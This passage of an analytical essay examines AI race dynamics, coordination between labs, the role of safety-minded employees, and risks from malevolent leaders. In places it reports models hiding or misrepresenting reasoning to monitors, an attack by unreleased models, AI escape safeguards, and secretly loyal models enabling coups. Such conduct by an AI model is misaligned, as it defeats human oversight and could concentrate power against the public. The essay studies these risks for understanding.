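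Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this concern can speed up a race. In the model, the first of two rivals to deploy AGI pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the AGI is safe. The other gets nothing, and a disaster costs each of them D. The advantage of going first is

(own chance of safety × V) − I + D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

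Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose that I is 20, D is 100, and a company thinks that it and its rival each have an 80% chance of building AGI safely. It will try to go first if the prize is worth more than 25. If it thinks its rival has only a 70% chance, a prize worth 12.5 is enough. If D is then raised to 200, the company will try to go first even if the prize is worth nothing. The more it fears a disaster, the more eager it is to deploy first. Its rival may be eager for the same reason, even though only one of them can be the safer one.

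This calculation assumes, as Altman did in 2015, that somebody will deploy AGI anyway. That belief can be self-fulfilling, since a project may become inevitable only because everyone who could stay out of it thinks it is. Tan calls the result a unilateralist's curse. In the original curse, an act has the same value whoever does it, but a founder may be right that it matters a great deal who builds AGI first.

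Founding a safer company can still increase the danger by adding a competitor. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30% if an existing company wins the race and 20% if the new company wins, and the new company has a one-in-three chance of winning. Its entry would lower the overall risk by a third of 10 percentage points, or about 3.3 points. But if the extra competition made every company hurry, raising the risk by 5 points whoever won, founding the company would do more harm than good. This example leaves out any good influence the new company might have on its rivals, which is the hope behind a race to the top.

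Founders are also poorly placed to judge how much safer they would be. People tend to favour their own ideas, and those who most overrate their own carefulness are the most likely to start a company because they think they would be safer. Other people's doubts could correct founders, but only if founders hear those doubts. *OpenAI and other news* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed optimism when OpenAI launched that it would do promising alignment research. In 2021 the author added that this had been misleading, because it left out "a bunch of pessimism".

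Nobody can observe what would have happened if these companies had not existed. But the argument can be used repeatedly, and people have used it against a company whose own founders had used it.

### Two rivals withhold a discovery

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic showed that rivals can also hold back together. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

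The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to switch to those standards quickly, and moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that a collapse of encryption was not imminent.

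Anthropic had handled two earlier discoveries differently. In July it published attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without exposing anyone.

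If the two companies had decided separately in December, each with a 10% chance of wrongly publishing, there would have been a 19% chance that at least one published the methods. Consulting each other and the government reduced that danger. But two separate discoveries suggest that others will find the same weaknesses, and the companies acknowledged that labs outside the United States are also doing research. Secrecy therefore only gives people time to replace the vulnerable systems, and it helps only if they do so before someone else finds the weaknesses.

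Coordination was poor at first. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the mixed messages confused even cybersecurity experts, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. People who relied on the vulnerable systems had to judge the danger without seeing the evidence.

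Deferring to one government also has limits. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when an act has international effects, deferring to national authorities can recreate the curse between countries. The US government may also want to keep a weakness secret, since it spies on other countries. And cooperation was easier here than it would be in slowing AI development, because neither company had to give up customers or a lead over the other.

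### When the dissenter is right

Deference can protect a mistaken consensus. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this example themselves and concede that more conformity might not have improved history overall.

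*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that giving people another general reason to conform would mostly slow progress. Fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone. The post lists people who did good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It says that people who want to stop a particular act should explain what harm it would do.

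Successful dissenters are easier to remember than failed ones, so such examples may be misleading. Many of them also don't meet the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, which applies to people who share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it. Tubman and the slaveholders did not share an aim. Some of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had been involved in the policies the papers exposed, and the argument for deferring to others is much weaker when they have something to hide.

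Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that society often manages the curse without anyone thinking about it. A researcher who finds a promising drug should usually pass it on despite doubts about its safety, because later tests exist to catch side effects. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where such safeguards may be missing, and Armstrong places future AI in all three groups.

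The calculations also assume independent mistakes, as Condorcet's jury theorem does. If all five actors relied on the same evidence and it misled them 10% of the time, the harmful act would happen 10% of the time instead of 41%. But a majority vote would also fail 10% of the time instead of 0.9%, so voting would not reduce the risk. A group therefore needs members who form their own views even if they act together, as a commenter on the LessWrong post suggested.

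### When it makes sense to act alone

The case for acting alone is strongest when a mistake would be small, easy to reverse, or harmful mainly to the actor. A company that delays its own training run fits this description fairly well, since it can resume whenever it likes. The case is weaker for releasing a powerful model's weights, because strangers would bear much of the risk and nobody could recall the copies.

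An actor may also have to decide alone when there is no time to consult anyone. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge a warning of incoming American missiles, and correctly treated it as a false alarm. Most decisions about AI allow more time than that. A company that says it can't wait for advice should be able to explain what would go wrong if it waited a few weeks.

When the people who would normally be consulted are part of the problem, someone thinking of dissenting can ask whether well-informed outsiders, including those the act would affect, would approve. Choosing the smallest step that would work also helps. An employee who learns that a company has skipped a promised safety test could tell the board or a regulator before going to the press. Any of these steps lets other people check the claim and decide what to do. Publishing the model or a dangerous method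 would take that decision away from them, and it is rarely necessary for exposing the skipped test.

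## What well-meaning people inside AI companies can change

People who work at frontier AI companies can make models safer, report a skipped safety test, refuse certain work, resign, or warn the public with more authority than an outsider has. Their employers have some reason to listen, since few people know how to train a frontier model and rivals compete to hire them. A well-meaning company can also turn down a customer or set an example that its rivals copy.

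### Ten worried employees

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. In *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), he imagines a company in a hurry where only ten employees seriously worry that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. The company's leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but do little about misalignment. The ten can gather evidence that might change their colleagues' minds, add safeguards to make it harder for an AI to escape, or do research towards a model that people could trust with later safety work.

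Well-meaning people inside an AI company may have little political capital, so the company must find it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Their safeguards therefore have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines ten such people having 3% of the company's computing power. The safeguards must also create almost no work for anyone else, because colleagues will remove whatever slows them down. Colleagues might accept checks on records of what the company's AI agents did overnight, but probably not a rule that makes every engineer wait for approval.

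This falls far short of what Shlegeris would want from a careful developer. He would want the chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use to be less than 1%, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get past the safeguards. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to that.

Some commenters thought even the modest plan was too hopeful. In a company with 1,000 researchers, the ten are 1% of the research staff, but one commenter expected them to get about 0.3% of the computing power, because managers would value their work less than other teams'. The same commenter thought almost every useful safeguard affects someone else's work. Others warned that managers might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move the most sensitive projects to a small trusted group.

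The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. The first warning from OpenAI's staff did not reach the leaders who restarted the tests. But after the attack, the company accepted safeguards that use far more computing power than ten people could have demanded beforehand. Worried employees may achieve the most by having a tested safeguard ready when an incident makes their managers willing to commit the resources it needs.

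Where these people work also matters. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 41%. A team that halved the risk at one company would lower the total to 38%, while teams that did so at all five would lower it to 23%. Shlegeris therefore wants every major developer to employ at least a few people who would work hard on the problem with a small budget. If one careless company is far ahead of the rest, he suggests that researchers at slower companies focus on safety methods that the leading company could adopt.

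### Joining a company that might cause a disaster

In November 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic design the character and constitution of its AI model, Claude. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's whole future in double-digit percentages, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He also thinks that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build superintelligence yet, and that the only serious justification for trying is that someone else may build it anyway.

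He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He grants that the work may matter less than it seems, since most of the danger from misalignment comes from AI systems that disobey their constitution, no matter how well it is written.

One objection is that Anthropic does more harm than good by speeding up the race. Carlsmith thinks it does more good on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Frontier companies are unusually well placed to study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, share their findings and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. He adds that a person can do good inside a harmful organisation. A new employee normally strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, but someone whose own work pushes in a better direction can be an exception.

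Other critics want safety-minded people to campaign from outside the companies for limits on AI, because the companies have strong reasons to resist them. Carlsmith agrees that limits are extremely important. But most proposed limits are meant to gain time, and someone has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. A company can also strengthen the case for limits by publishing evidence of AI's dangers.

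He has a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He calls this a real concern and accepts that he is adding to it. As the example with five companies suggests, a researcher who would be one of hundreds at Anthropic might reduce the total risk more as the eleventh worried employee somewhere else. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay, who advises people thinking of quitting AI companies, usually tells them to stay if their company has very few safety staff, but does not give this advice to Anthropic employees.

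Working for a company can also change what people say and believe. Before he started, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He can publish other views on AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expects some informal pressure, and says that if he can't write as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

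Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest about money. Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares, so someone who judges a model too dangerous to release may lose a lot of money by saying so. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, and to reconsider later. Another Anthropic employee had made a binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity. The pledge reduces his personal conflict of interest but does not remove it, because a donor who cares about the charity also wants the shares to be worth more.

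Carlsmith was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. Within four months, the company gave up its best-known promise to accept such a cost.

### The race to the top

Amodei's broader answer to the charge that Anthropic makes the race worse is his theory of a race to the top, in which a careful, successful company leads its rivals to copy its safety practices. The aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to spread them through something like market forces. Amodei stresses that this is different from building safe AI before someone else builds dangerous AI. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and the public can supervise the industry better if it sees detailed analyses of the risks.

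Hiring puts pressure on AI companies to adopt responsible practices. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks those recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

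Competition for staff can spread cheap precautions quite well, but it is unlikely to spread expensive restraint unless many researchers care enough to leave companies that don't adopt it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a practice would cost a rival $20 million a year, and that without it the rival loses ten researchers, each worth $5 million a year more to the company than a replacement. Adopting the practice saves $50 million a year, so the rival copies it. A pause that cost $10 billion would be worth copying only if it attracted 2,000 such researchers.

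Amodei concedes what he calls a real tension. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Whether the strategy works depends on the size of the two effects. In the earlier example of a safer newcomer with a one-in-three chance of winning, the added competition outweighed the benefit and raised the total risk from 30% to about 31.7%. To offset that increase, the newcomer's influence would have to lower the older company's risk by at least 2.5 percentage points.

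If the newcomer catches up, it has an even chance of winning, but both companies may rush more. If the added risk grows from 5 percentage points to 8, the total risk reaches 33%, and the newcomer must make its rival more than 6 points safer to do any good. A company using this strategy therefore needs more influence over its rivals as it gets closer to the lead.

Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, though he admits the company has made many mistakes. His evidence about hiring is his own experience, and no outsider has measured the effect. The history of company safety policies is a better test because the dates of those policies are known.

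### What spread and what did not

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, defining levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

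Other companies then published policies of their own. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies in 2025, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. At least eight of the twenty companies had not yet published one, but twelve policies was still a large change in two years. According to GovAI, such policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

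This is good evidence that a practice can spread from one company to an industry and then into law, but weaker evidence for the hiring mechanism, because governments organised the Seoul summit and asked for the commitments.

The promise to pause fared worse. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy, saying it reinforced what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent. The new version calls for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, but it no longer commits the company to halt development if its models outpace its safety procedures, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). Anthropic said it had hoped the industry would reach agreement about the risks, which had not happened. It argued that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

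Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That reasoning is sound if rivals will race regardless, and the same reasoning leads both companies to race in a prisoner's dilemma. But it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic had apparently expected other companies to match it, but they matched only the less demanding part.

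*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some decided that no company's safety promises were worth anything. This loss of trust does practical harm even if Anthropic behaves no differently. In a stag hunt, a company slows down only if it is confident enough that its rivals will too, and a company that has withdrawn one promise to stop will find it harder to give its rivals that confidence. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, and a company can revise its own policy whenever it likes, whether to strengthen or weaken it.

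Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted that OpenAI also dismantled its mission alignment team in February. The team's task was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone.

By August, OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model because of the danger it could pose to cybersecurity, while Anthropic had said its own most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public. Three months later, Anthropic delayed a training run without having promised in writing to do so. The company could therefore still slow down after dropping its pledge, but nobody could count on it.

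Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the pressure they complain about. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports his view that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His criticism is fairer to the industry as a whole than to Anthropic, which backed the state laws on frontier AI, although none of those laws requires anyone to pause.

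### Refusing a customer

Employees who refuse to work on a project are most likely to stop it when nobody else will do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other companies continued the project, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise, citing global competition over AI.

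In early 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement still allowed broad military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

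Anthropic took the dispute to court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

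The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This reasoning is awkward for AI safety because the control a developer needs to prevent misuse of its models can also make it look like a threat to its government.

The refusal had one commercial benefit. In the following days Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts, Atlas Daily reported. This roughly fits Amodei's theory, in which customers who reward a company for its principles give its rivals a reason to imitate it. But the reward was not enough to make OpenAI hold out for the same terms, which would have left the department with fewer alternative suppliers.

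Even people who dislike mass surveillance may object to a private company deciding what an elected government's army can do, but a supplier is normally free to refuse a contract, and the government could have bought from someone else without punishing Anthropic. The dispute shows how little protection a company has when it refuses the one customer that can also regulate it. It also suggests that limits on military AI will last only if they come from a law or from all the main suppliers together.

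### A request from more than 1,300 employees

Individual employees face the same difficulty as individual companies. An employee who speaks up alone may lose a promotion and change nothing, but hundreds who speak together are hard to dismiss. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. He hoped it would establish common knowledge, meaning that people in the industry would know that others shared their concern and that those others knew it too.

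The signers wanted the US government to help create international ways to slow automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That made it easier to sign for people who thought a slowdown was premature and for company leaders, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

The number of signers grew from 1,171 in late July to more than 1,300 by September. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from 28 July that compares the number of signers with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

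| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

So at least nine in ten employees at each company had not signed by then. Some presumably disagreed, while others may not have heard of the statement or have worried about their jobs. On a copy of the list from the same day, 267 of the 1,134 signers had withheld their names. Mowshowitz notes that support was much stronger among the best-known people, which is unusual for an employee petition and helps explain why both companies were comfortable with it.

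Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement's wording was far too soft. It says only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers were this divided over whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording understates the danger but thinks many of the signers would not have signed a blunter statement.

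The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, went further in a personal comment, saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Events since then support the signers' milder claim. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic later delayed a training run by at least six weeks. But no company has slowed down alone for long enough to fall behind its competitors.

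### Leaving and speaking out

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought staff at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

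When Coxon resigned, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). The blogger paddo (2026) noted in *I Agree With Jacob* that they eventually had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received. Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

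Two senior colleagues supported Coxon without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. At Anthropic, at least, an employee could say such things in public and keep their job.

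Critics suspect that the companies exaggerate the power of their products in these warnings in order to raise their valuations and invite rules that would protect them from new competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said he had heard executives express it in private. His resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's warning, because he gave up a job at a company that was about to sell shares to the public, but it does not show that he was right.

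The effect on Anthropic is harder to judge. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and four days after the resignation he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The resignation may have influenced the essay or its timing, but it was not the only source of pressure. OpenAI's leaders had issued similar warnings a few days before Coxon's, and more than a thousand employees had signed the July statement. As paddo observes, Amodei's reply showed that he and Coxon largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether to keep building.

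How much a resignation weakens a company's safety research depends on the person's job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure took no one away from Anthropic's safety research. If a company has ten safety researchers and one quits, it loses a tenth of them. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay who has talked to many people who left AI companies over safety says most left because they found the work unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere, not as a protest. Another commenter counted about six who had openly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left.

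Employees who stay can also talk to reporters. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. According to the article, the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it.

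Several employees told Mills that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and some feared that they would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also rejected a proposal to keep the best models for internal use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson said. The attack on Hugging Face supports that view, because it came from models that OpenAI had not released.

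Anonymity protects the people who speak but makes their claims hard to check, and outsiders cannot tell how many employees agree with them. The article cannot have caused Anthropic's training delay. The company announced the delay publicly six days after the article appeared, but its spokesperson had already mentioned it to Mills.

### Lending a good name to a dangerous business

Well-meaning employees also help a company's reputation. People who trust a respected safety researcher may trust the researcher's employer, and politicians may feel less need to regulate a company that seems to employ its own critics. Safety work can also help the business directly, since customers prefer a model that does what they ask. Someone who believes the enterprise is reckless could conclude that its most conscientious employees do the most to keep it going.

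Carlsmith partly accepts this objection, admitting that his choice signals more confidence in Anthropic than in some of its competitors. To limit any false impression, he published his estimate of the danger along with his reasons for joining, and he does not consider it his job to defend the company. Hubinger's posts also helped limit false impressions, since readers could hardly take them as a promise that Anthropic had the problem under control. The objection is stronger against employees who share these fears but say nothing, or whose contracts keep them quiet.

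The usual argument for staying at an AI company is that it would carry on without the person who left and be less careful. That is probably true of any one person, but the same argument would justify staying at any company, however badly it behaved. It would also stop being true if enough people left at once. An employee who relies on this argument should therefore know in advance what would make them leave.

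Such a line is hard to draw. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal view in an interview that a reader quoted in response to Carlsmith. He said he would want no part in a project whose AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what stopping could achieve. Announcing a stop might persuade governments and rivals to act, or they might dismiss it and continue the race.

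In the autumn of 2026, Coxon's posts reached a huge audience, a senator promised a bill, and the heads of rival companies endorsed a slower pace within hours of Amodei's essay. These events suggest that a company that stopped now would probably be taken more seriously than it would have been a year earlier, though no rival has promised to stop too.

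## Whether good intentions survive power

An employee of an AI company can refuse, resign or warn the public, but the few people who run the company decide whether it stops. If these leaders are honest and want AI to go well for everyone, a good outcome might rest on their character. This could fail in three ways. The people who seek and win power may be worse than average. Power and money may spoil the judgement of people who started out well. Finally, a bad leader may replace a good one.

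### Who seeks and wins power

The psychologists Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare (2010) assessed 203 managers and executives whom seven companies had picked for development programmes. Eight of them, or 3.9%, scored above the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with about 1% of the general population. Colleagues tended to rate the high scorers as charismatic but poor at managing. Because the study found only eight cases, the true share among such managers could be from about 2% to 8%.

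Larger studies find a much weaker effect. Karen Landay and colleagues (2019) combined 92 samples and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured the personalities of 671 students and found that, about 14 years later, the selfish and manipulative ones had gained no more power in their careers than the rest. Intimidating people helped them, but their lack of generosity held them back.

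Even a weak correlation between psychopathic traits and power can matter at the very top. If both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.07 would double the share of people with extreme psychopathic traits, from 1% to 2%, among the most powerful 0.01% of people. The other 98% would not be extreme cases, so selection alone gives little reason to assume the worst of any particular leader.

### What power and money do to judgement

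The evidence that power changes people is mixed. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked 57 people to remember either having power over someone or being in someone else's power, and then to draw a capital E on their forehead. Of those who remembered having power, 33% drew the letter so that it looked backwards to others, compared with 12% of the rest. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at seeing things from another point of view. In the 2016 Many Labs 3 project, about 20 laboratories repeated the experiment with thousands of participants and found no such effect.

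Studies of wealth also conflict. Paul Piff and colleagues (2012) watched 152 cars approach a pedestrian at a crossing in California. Nearly half of the drivers of the most expensive cars failed to give way, while all the drivers of the cheapest ones did. But Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) examined large surveys, some with more than 30,000 people, from several countries and mostly found that higher-class people gave a larger share of their income to charity and volunteered more.

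An experiment by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) comes closer to the situation of a company leader, because it gave people real power over money. The 478 participants played a game in which leaders set their own and their followers' earnings. Leaders with more followers, or with more options to choose from, more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. In a second study of 240 people, honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The results suggest that the opportunity to abuse power corrupts people more reliably than feeling powerful does. However, the sums were small and the games short, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

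### Who comes next

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, which made the timing of their replacement close to random. They estimated that a substantially better leader (by one standard deviation) raised economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Growth often changed markedly after a leader's death in autocracies, but they found no clear effect in democracies, so a leader's character seems to matter most where there are fewest checks on it.

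Dictatorships usually survive the dictator's death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. A good ruler's power can also pass to a bad successor. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom many historians admire, left his unchecked power to his son Commodus, who became notorious for cruelty.

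### Malevolent leaders

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) worry about the rare leader who is far worse than average. They focus on people with very high levels of at least some of the traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits tend to occur together, and many people have mild versions of them. The main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, because each combined mass killing with personal cruelty and a cult of his own greatness.

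Such a person in charge of an AI project might ignore warning signs, because psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking. He might also be more willing to make threats, which would make conflicts between AI powers more likely to end in disaster. In the worst case, he could use AI to make his rule permanent.

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider risks such as war and corruption "fairly weak". Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain much of that harm. But Mikhail Gorbachev, also an autocrat, led the same party as Stalin and governed far less brutally, so personality probably made some difference.

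They mainly propose developing tests that people can't cheat and using them to screen candidates for powerful jobs. People can easily fake their answers in current questionnaires and interviews. The most dangerous people also have the self-control to avoid committing crimes or being diagnosed, so psychologists have mostly studied the ones who got caught. Asking candidates' former colleagues might work better.

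Screening for malevolence helps much less if candidates can fool the test. Suppose 40 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It flags 32 malevolent people and 96 harmless ones, and the malevolent share among those who pass falls from 4% to 0.9%. If malevolent candidates learn to fool the test, so that it catches only 20% of them, the share falls only to 3.6%, and the employer still turns away the 96 harmless candidates. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours says it thinks work on this problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

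### Fanatics

People can also do terrible things because they are certain they are right. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay, defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Fanatical actors accounted for about 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period, while democracies accounted for less than 3%. These figures depend on debatable choices, such as which actors to class as fanatical, but the gap between fanatical actors and democracies is large.

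The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed with all three of the following: that people should create hell if it did not exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. If each country supplied about 180 people, each figure could be off by roughly five points. Endorsing hell in a survey is also very different from creating it. Still, the answers suggest that an AI that carried out its owner's wishes exactly could be dangerous even if the owner were not a sadist.

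A fanatic can be sincere, unselfish and ready to die for the cause. But unlike a well-meaning actor, he does not want things to go well for his enemies. The essay contrasts fanatics with Martin Luther King Jr., who held strong convictions but stayed open to evidence, worked with people of other races and rejected violence.

A commenter on the essay objected that confident, seemingly rational worldviews can be dangerous too, citing the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The objection is especially relevant to AI companies, whose leaders sometimes describe plans to benefit all of humanity, though most people have never discussed those plans.

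### When rulers no longer need followers

Soldiers and officials can refuse a government's orders, and they can refuse to join a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check on power, even in an established democracy.

Suppose a leader needs 20 commanders for a coup, and each has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is only 12%. If AI systems replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to 59%. If they replace all 20, nobody is left to refuse. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal may lead to many, which would make human forces a better safeguard than the example suggests.

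Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, with no clear rule for what happens when an order breaks the law. The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to him. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass on that loyalty, until systems secretly loyal to him were running parts of the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack other people's weapons.

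*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how the last of these could begin with an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model. Holding back the strongest models, as OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in late 2026, protects the public from misuse by outsiders, but it also leaves those models in the hands of a few people.

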